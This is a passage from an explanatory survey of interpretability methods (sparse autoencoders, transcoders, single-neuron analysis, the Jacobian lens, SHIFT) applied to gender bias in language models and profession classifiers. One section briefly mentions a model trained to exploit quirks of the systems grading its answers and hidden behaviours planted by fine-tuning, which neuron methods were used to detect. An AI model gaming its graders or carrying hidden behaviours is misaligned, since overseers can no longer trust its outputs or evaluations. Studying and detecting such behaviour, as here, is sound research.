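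"Scaling Monosemanticity" says that the existence of safety-related features should surprise nobody, given what is in the training text, and shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. It claims that researchers can find many such features and use them to change a model's output, but it doesn't claim to have shown that any feature is useful for safety. It considers when the features become active a more interesting question than whether they exist.

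A feature for discussing or recognising bias is not evidence that a model is biased. A model without one would have trouble explaining discrimination, moderating a forum or detecting a slur in a question. The smallest dictionary has separate features for criticism of left-wing and right-wing politics, so having such a feature does not show that Claude leans either way. Features for harmful content can also contribute to refusals. When someone asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the largest estimated contribution to the word "cannot" in its reply was a general harm feature that was active on descriptions of drugs, theft, violence and slurs.

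If researchers found that Claude treated job applicants unequally, they could check whether a particular feature was active during those decisions and whether ablating it removed the difference.

For gender, the autoencoder was also not clearly better than a much simpler method. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that worked well for steering and built a simple direction for each by subtracting the activations of one or two counterexamples from those of one or two examples. The simple directions for gender bias and agreement steered the model about as well as the learned features did. The other five failed, including those for secrecy and flattery. The researchers add that simple directions might work as well as features if they were built from more examples.

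### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* described a method for tracing these connections. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and newer model.

The method uses transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation through a small number of active features. A transcoder also uses a small number of active features, but it takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the output of that layer or a later one. It therefore approximates a step in the computation rather than the state between steps. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer version, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for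 Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders also give more interpretable features.

Researchers replace the neurons with the trained transcoder and call the result a replacement model. They use this model to build an attribution graph for one prompt at a time.

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active on each token.
2. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3, and the product of its direction and the encoder weights of a "Texas" feature is 0.5. "Dallas" then adds 1.5 to the total that determines the strength of "Texas".
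3. Calculate in the same way how much each feature contributes to the logit of the answer.
4. Keep the largest contributions and draw them as arrows.

In the standard example, researchers ask the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The "Texas" features are evidence that the model works out the state on the way to its answer, though it could also have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, since the two names often occur together.

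The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to confirm it by intervening on the original model. If the "Texas" features supply the state, replacing them with "California" features should change the answer to Sacramento. This check matters because the transcoder learns only to match the output of the neuron layers, and the image networks discussed earlier showed that two networks can produce the same output while working differently inside.

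The replacement model replaces the neurons but keeps the attention heads, so a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence without explaining, in terms of features, why a head attended to "Dallas". This is a serious gap for the study of bias, because some heads in GPT-2 attended to whichever person's job fit the stereotype for a pronoun. Templeton and colleagues had already warned that attention heads probably have their own superposition problem. The transcoder is also an approximation, and the parts of the computation that it fails to reproduce have no labels.

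### Different seeds, different features

All this work assumes that the learned features belong to the model. They might instead depend on the autoencoder, in which case training it again would produce different ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. Only the random seed that set their starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder weights or decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

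Only 42% of the features were shared between autoencoders. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear and accurate labels, although shared features had better label scores on average. One of these unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each dictionary may be drawing a different sample from a very large stock of real features. Alternatively, many divisions of the same activations may be equally good, as the feature splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests. Paulo and Belrose favour something like the second explanation. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list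 of the features the model really uses.

The amount of disagreement depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty, the kind Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that smaller dictionaries of that kind shared more than 90% of their features. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, and Anthropic's largest had 256 times as many features as the one for Llama. The 30% figure may therefore be too low or too high for Claude 3 Sonnet.

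In a study of bias, failing to find a feature for a stereotype is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because training the sparse autoencoder with another random seed might have produced one.

### Clear labels in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether good label scores show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, and the others had random embeddings too. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

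They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones, especially in the larger models. Only the control's scores were about at chance.

The explanation is probably regularity in the text itself. In a network with random weights, "bridge" still enters as the same list of numbers every time, and random multiplications preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that is active on "bridge" and little else. The label "the word bridge" will predict when the feature is active almost perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues found support for this explanation when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range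 of tokens, while in the random models they mostly responded to only one or a few.

One objection to autoencoder features is that their average label scores don't distinguish trained models from random ones. Autoencoders may still find more in trained models, and the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has other evidence in its favour. It responds to the same bridge in several languages and in photographs, which have no tokens in common, and amplifying it changes the output as expected. There is no reason to expect an untrained network to connect these inputs. But most of the millions of features in that study have only an automatic label, and the objection is strong for those.

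### Against a plain probe

If autoencoders separate a model's real concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a simple probe on them. They then compared this probe with five standard methods that worked directly on the activations.

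Researchers don't know in advance which method will work best, so the study imitated the choice they would face. For each task, it selected the method that did best on one set of examples and measured that method's AUC on another, once with the autoencoder probes included and once without. With plenty of data, the autoencoder probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average AUC. They also gave no meaningful improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes, and they did worse than a plain probe in a direct comparison when some of the labels were wrong.

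The study's results also depended heavily on how the methods were compared. Autoencoder probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. With the whole text, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use the whole text too. Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder probes did slightly better, but that result came from one dataset, and Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline may have been weak.

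A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase. It seems to have represented some English words rather than a kind of room. The bridge feature passed a similar test, so researchers have to check each feature separately.

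The learned features had one modest success on CoLA, the test of grammatical sentences that the previous section used to measure damage. Many of CoLA's labels are wrong, and a single feature was better than the plain probe at classifying the mislabelled sentences correctly. But the plain probe could also reveal that the labels were bad.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their work one rigorous data point, not a wholesale critique. Detecting a concept is only a proxy for understanding a model, and they accept that even a perfect list of a model's features might not help a probe much. However, other evidence also counted against sparse autoencoders. In a separate study of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to mention a concept steered it better than an autoencoder feature did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these results by making research on sparse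 autoencoders a lower priority.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend the method by distinguishing between detecting or producing known concepts and discovering new ones. In the tests it lost, researchers named a concept in advance and used the autoencoder to detect or produce it. Peng and colleagues think it was bound to do poorly there, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, and because developers have trained language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge". Its advantage is that it supplies a list of concepts without anyone having to name them first. Researchers have used such lists to find which themes in news headlines predict clicks, and which themes in speeches to Congress predict the speaker's party.

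This distinction applies well to the study of bias. A researcher who suspects that a hiring model relies on gender can train a probe for gender and doesn't need an autoencoder. If the researcher doesn't know what the model relies on, they could search through the autoencoder's features and discover that the model favours applicants who mention a certain sport. Peng and colleagues list this kind of audit among the promising uses of autoencoders.

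Their argument also makes the disagreement between seeds less of a problem, since a dictionary that lacks some concepts can still contain others, and researchers can train several. It doesn't answer Heap's objection, because a discovery still depends on an accurate label. Kantamneni's results suggest also testing whether a simpler method leads to the same discovery. One feature in that study appeared to separate human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the collection more often ended in a full stop. The feature revealed a flaw in the dataset, but the researchers also found that flaw by looking at which tokens most activated a plain probe.

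By late 2026 the dispute was still unsettled, but its focus had shifted to reliability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well without producing reproducible features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the comparison with random baselines, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests used to evaluate autoencoders. Other papers try to repair the method. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) looks for the causes of unreliable TopK features, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the distortion caused by a few activation entries far larger than the rest.

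A labelled feature is best treated as a suggestion about what a model encodes. It becomes much more credible if it reappears when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder with another random seed, if it still activates when the same idea is expressed in another language or wording, and if ablating it at its normal strength changes the model's output. Some researchers have applied ablation to fairness by removing gender features from a classifier that predicts professions. Others have returned to studying the model's own neurons, which don't depend on the autoencoder's seed.

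## Single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

Everyone who downloads Llama 3.1 8B gets the same 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of 32 layers, but two sparse autoencoders trained on the model learn partly different features. If researchers found gender in particular neurons, it would be in units of the model itself rather than in units an analyst built.

Most researchers gave up on single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) trace this to three observations. First, a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, and automatic descriptions of what makes it fire often fit poorly. Second, the encoding of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Third, each fact seems to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic,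 reconsider all three by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron in Llama is slightly more complicated than the simple kind described in the first section. It computes two weighted sums of the activation, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and combines them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

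The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If *g* is 4 and *u* is −2, the neuron's activation *a* is −7.9. If *g* is −4 and *u* is still −2, the gate is nearly closed and *a* is only 0.14.

Like the simple kind, the neuron then adds *a* times a fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. When the activation *a* is negative, the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, −*w*, so researchers often study a neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately.

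### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what *w* means. The lens turns a list of numbers from the middle of a model into a ranking of tokens. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), an Anthropic study that looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words.

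1. Choose a layer *ℓ* and run a prompt. Calculate how fast each entry of the final activation, at the same token and at every later one, changes as each entry of the activation at layer *ℓ* changes. These rates form a square table called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over all positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. This gives one table for the layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

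3. Multiply the activation by this table, rescale the result, and compare it with the stored list for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

4. Read off the tokens with the highest scores. To interpret a neuron, use *w* or −*w* in place of the activation.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the table and compares the activation directly with the stored lists. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose a neuron adds (1, 0), which the later layers turn into (0.2, 0.9) on average, and the stored list is (0, 1) for "John" and (1, 0) for "bread". Leaving out the rescaling, the J-lens score is 0.9 for "John" and 0.2 for "bread". The logit lens score is 0 for "John" and 1 for "bread", which would lead a researcher to label the neuron "bread".

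The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to mention a concept and how that prompt uses it. Averaging over prompts leaves the general tendency, but a neuron whose effect varies a lot with context may then get an uninformative label. The lens can also name only concepts that are single tokens. "She" and "nurse" are each likely to be one token, but "male nurse" is not. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

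Gurnee and colleagues argue that these verbalizable states work somewhat like the "global workspace" of one theory of human consciousness, in which a few items become available to many processes at once. This is a much larger claim than Shone and Dunlap need. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, accepts that the lens gives access to a kind of working memory, but predicts that it will be a limited tool in practice, good for generating hypotheses. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on GPT-2, an older model, so the lens may not suit every model equally well.

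### One neuron for two Johns

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of the model. It is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone look like a typical jumble. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the relevant direction is −*w* rather than *w*.

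The neuron in this example has a single effect, which is to promote a name, but that isn't the same as representing either the program or the evangelist. Similarly, a neuron that promotes "she" might be active after "nurse", after "my mother" and after a mention of a ship, and only the first would suggest a stereotype. Researchers can learn which word a neuron promotes from its output label, but they still need to look at its inputs to find out why.

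A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. Each case is an occasion when a neuron is active, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the neurons of the same Llama model into smaller parts. Their method, ROTATE, analyzes a neuron's weights without running text through the model. They observed that when the weights of a neuron with one coherent meaning are compared with the vocabulary, a few tokens get extreme scores and the rest get scores near zero, a pattern called high kurtosis. ROTATE therefore rotates a neuron's weights to find the directions with the highest kurtosis, which they call vocabulary channels. If a neuron has several channels, it contains smaller interpretable units.

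Both results could be right. Suppose −*w* raises the logits of "John" and "bread" equally, by 3. In a sentence about the Gospels, where "John" starts at 2 and "bread" at −8, "John" ends up about 22,000 times as probable as "bread". The second meaning is then in the weights but has no effect on that prediction.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether encodings change between layers by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This fits the design of the residual stream as a running sum, but is harder to reconcile with Gurnee's finding that the logit lens gives unreadable results in earlier layers. The two findings may be compatible, because the meaning was not preserved exactly or in every layer, and a small drift at each layer could add up over twenty layers.

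For facts, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off until the model answered wrongly. This usually took many neurons, which supports the older observation that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. An association between nurses and women may also be spread across many neurons rather than held in one.

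### Goodfire's modes

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that models can be interpreted, reached similar conclusions with other methods. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their classic evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a snail's shell.

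Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main function. His new estimate for GPT-2 XL, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, is about 70%. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't comparable to the 90%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. For example, a category such as "pointed things" can include many different things.

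In the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues try to define "one job" more precisely. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. When a neuron is strongly active, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group similar patterns into modes. Two inputs that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

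AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers scored in three ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
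- A model wrote new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text, which seldom includes a passage that almost fits the description. The description "female nurses" might pass even if the neuron fires equally strongly for male nurses. The simulation is a harder test because the description has to supply values that the rest of the model can use.

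Good scores for neurons also don't show that neurons are special. A random direction in the same layer might have readable modes too, since random networks have been found to have features with accurate labels. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as a baseline. The scores support treating neurons as natural units only to the extent that neurons do better than these directions. In Claude 3 Sonnet, learned features scored better than neurons.

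### Fewer in proportion, more in number

Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons hardly matter for any one token. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text.

An average loss like this can hide a social bias. If ablation lowers the probability of the correct pronoun from 90% to 50%, the loss on that token rises by about 0.6. If such a token occurs once in 10,000, the average loss rises by 0.00006. A 2.9% rise on a loss of 2 is about a thousand times as large, so some of the "weak" activations could still matter for pronouns.

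inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by a new research group, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The group fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
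| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rises. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also excludes a group of neurons that are always on in its model. With those included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% with a more efficient ranking. So even if every neuron has a clear description, a complete account of one prediction in a large model might involve hundreds of thousands of them. Nanda's other worry, that a partial reading can't guarantee a complete picture, applies more strongly at that scale.

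### Readable units with misleading connections

Llama's 458,752 neurons all write into activations with 4,096 entries, so their output vectors have to overlap even if each neuron has one meaning. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that, conversely, a neuron can respond to several things without any superposition, for instance when a model has no more features than dimensions but the features' directions don't line up with its neurons. Evidence that each neuron has one meaning therefore doesn't show whether the model stores overlapping features.

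Overlap creates useless connections. In the triangle from the first section, anything that adds "French" to the activation also lowers the reading for "cooking", even though French text is no less likely to be about cooking. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe this problem in artificial networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider it central to moving from explaining single prompts to explaining a whole model.

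Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a trained transformer. Their model, also built at Anthropic, has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and activations with 256 entries. They treated tokens, positions and the features of a transcoder as units, and calculated the direct connection, or virtual weight, between each pair. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" along the direct path to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

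There is no doubt about what the two units mean, because both are tokens. The misleading part is the connection.

Turner and colleagues use two measurements to separate useful connections from interference. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the average loss rises when they ablate it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it, and its small effect was harmful. The connection to "E" ranked second by effectiveness, behind the one to "T", which follows "IN" more often.

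Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. That still left tens of millions of connections in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. Large weights aren't always misleading. For example, the strongest connections from a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, as expected.

A large weight between a "nurse" neuron and a "she" neuron therefore would not show that a model uses the stereotype. The two neurons might never be active together, or other components might outweigh the connection's effect. Helpfulness wouldn't identify an unfair connection either, because if most nurses in the training text are women, a link from "nurse" to "she" lowers the loss and counts as helpful.

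### What a gender neuron would settle

None of these studies was designed to examine social bias. In Gurnee's, the lens revealed the word "bias" inside a model trained to exploit quirks of the systems that grade its answers, but the word there is unrelated to social groups. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on harmful text and on hidden behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

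The second post also compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This would be useful for studying bias. Fine-tuning could almost completely change the lists of important edges in GPT-2 and Llama, but a neuron keeps its place in the network, so researchers can check whether its inputs or its output have changed.

A neuron exists whether or not anyone studies it, but its label depends on the analyst's choice of lens, the threshold for strong activity, and how different two uses must be to count as two modes. If gender is spread over many neurons, the analyst also has to decide which ones belong to the group. A direction across those neurons could be a better description of what the model does than any one neuron, even though an analyst had to find it.

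An experiment on Llama could test this directly. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the Jacobian lens for 12 models, including Llama. Researchers could use it to find the neurons that promote "she" after "The nurse said that", ablate them, and compare the effect with that of ablating equally active neurons chosen at random. If the preference for "she" shrank after "nurse" but not after "woman", the neurons would encode the stereotype. If it shrank after both, they would probably encode the pronoun.

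## Gender in a classifier of professions

A program that guesses people's jobs from their biographies can make clear errors, unlike a language model that continues "The nurse said that" with "she". If the program labels a male nurse a professor, researchers can count the error and test whether his gender caused it.

### The Bias in Bios data

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They searched for openings such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", took the occupation from that opening sentence, and trained classifiers to predict it from the rest of the text. They inferred each person's gender from pronouns, so the data includes only women and men.

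The researchers' simplest classifier used only which words a biography contained. It correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a group even more male than the profession. When the researchers removed first names and swapped "she" and "he", 5.5% of this classifier's predictions changed, as did 12.2% of the predictions from a classifier that averaged word vectors. These changes are unequal treatment, because nothing else in the biographies differed.

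Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the text narrowed but did not close the gaps between women and men, and hardly affected overall accuracy. New classifiers still correctly guessed gender from the shortened biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, even on a sample with as many women as men in each occupation. Words like "husband", "mother" and "women" helped them do so.

### A training set that fits two rules

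Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used two of these occupations to build a much harder test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses. A classifier can get every training example right by learning to recognise either profession or gender, because the labels don't distinguish between the two. The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

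The researchers ran each biography through a language model, averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They did this with Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. They scored each classifier on profession and on gender. The gender score counts "professor" as a guess of "man" and "nurse" as a guess of "woman". A classifier that always identifies the profession scores 100% on profession and 50% on gender.

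The two scores together show how a classifier handles people who don't fit the pattern. Let *a* be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, where both rules give the same answer. Let *b* be the share of male nurses and female professors for whom it follows the profession. Then

$$\text{profession} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a+(1-b)}{2}$$

The Pythia classifier scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender, so it gave the shared answer 99% of the time when the profession and gender rules agreed, and followed gender about three times out of four when they disagreed.

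The training biographies alone did not determine this preference. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the same two professions and found that those built on Gemma-2-2B mostly learned profession, scoring 86% for profession and 64% for gender. The Gemma classifier in the study by Marks and colleagues favoured gender, scoring 67.7% for profession and 81.9% for gender. The two studies used different layers and training settings, and Marks and colleagues chose a layer from which the classifier generalised badly, to leave room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the gender score fell below 55% when the batch size, the number of examples a classifier sees between adjustments, was large.

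### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues call their remedy SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). It uses the features that sparse autoencoders learn at many points in the model.

1. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with the largest effects. The estimate averages the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero, which makes it more accurate than plain attribution patching. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.
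2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. Marks and colleagues kept a feature for "RN" and "nurse". They rejected one that was active on female words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". In all, they rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma ones.
3. Ablate the rejected features.
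4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the original training set, with the features still ablated.

Most methods for removing an unwanted signal require data in which that signal would lead to the wrong answer, such as labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Here the person needs no such examples and doesn't have to suspect beforehand that the classifier uses gender.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

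| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
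| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as those trained on balanced data. Without retraining, ablation hurt the Gemma classifier more than the other one, lowering its accuracy on the easy cases, male professors and female nurses, from nearly 100% to about 78%. Either the rejected features had also helped identify the profession, or the ablation had disturbed something else.

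The neurons had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them using gender labels from the balanced set, and they still did worse than features picked by a person without those labels. The neurons most responsible for the gender signal were also useful for recognising the profession. People who rated the units for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 100 gave an average of 81.5 to the features with the largest effects on this task and 36 to the corresponding neurons. (Marks and colleagues use "neuron" broadly, to include single entries of the residual stream.)

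The keyword classifier is a stronger baseline. Its only inputs are the similarities between a biography's activations and those of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It needs no autoencoder, and on Gemma it came within five points of SHIFT with retraining, but someone has to list the relevant concepts in advance.

Retraining could have brought the bias back, since any remaining trace of gender would still predict every training label. Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender could still be read from word vectors after debiasing. But here the gender score stayed near 50%, which is good evidence that the new classifier relies little on gender. It is weaker evidence that the gender information is gone, because a classifier that can already predict the label from the profession gains little from using gender. Training a probe for gender on the altered activations would test this more directly.

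### Editing a concept or deleting some words

A token's embedding doesn't depend on context, so a feature found there can respond only to the token itself. Ablating a feature that responds to "she" is therefore almost the same as deleting the word. Marks and colleagues note in an appendix that many of the features behind the Pythia classifier simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

Karvonen and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind SHIFT, measured how much each part of Pythia contributed to the gain. Without ablation, the classifier was 59% accurate on profession. Ablating the selected features only at the embedding raised this to 86%, ablating only those in the later layers raised it to 84%, and ablating both sets raised it to 88%.

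Other researchers then tried to remove the bias without autoencoders. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained classifiers on the same male professors and female nurses. A classifier that read Pythia's activations at layer 1 reached 93.7% on the balanced set, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, but one at layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used, reached only 86.5%. A classifier that used a different model's embeddings and no transformer layers reached 92.7%, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data with the gendered words left in. The 92.7% comes from a single run, so the lead of almost four points may be luck, but deleting the gendered words worked at least as well as training on unbiased data.

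This undermines the test more than it undermines SHIFT. If averaging the embeddings is enough to tell nurses from professors, and deleting pronouns is enough to remove the bias, then a method can succeed on this task without editing a concept of gender deep in the model. In the Gemma experiment, Marks and colleagues used no embedding features, so their edits took place in later layers. But features in later layers can also respond to single words, so that experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

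Deleting words works well here partly because the two professions are easy to tell apart. Gendered words like "husband" remain in the text, but they are weaker clues to profession than "hospital" and "research". De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted nearly the same words in their study of 28 occupations and still found gaps between women and men. They suggest that a classifier may use gender to separate occupations that are otherwise similar but have different proportions of women, such as physician and surgeon.

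The comparison leaves out SHIFT's advantage that a person reading through the 67 features could discover that gender is the problem and that a list of words captures it. Deleting pronouns requires someone to know both beforehand. To show that this advantage matters, researchers would need a task in which the unwanted signal is hard to see and not tied to particular words.

Later work has mostly used SHIFT as a test of autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose ratings agreed only moderately with a person's. They added reviews from Amazon, where the classifier has to separate the type of product from whether the reviewer liked it, and scored each autoencoder by

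$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

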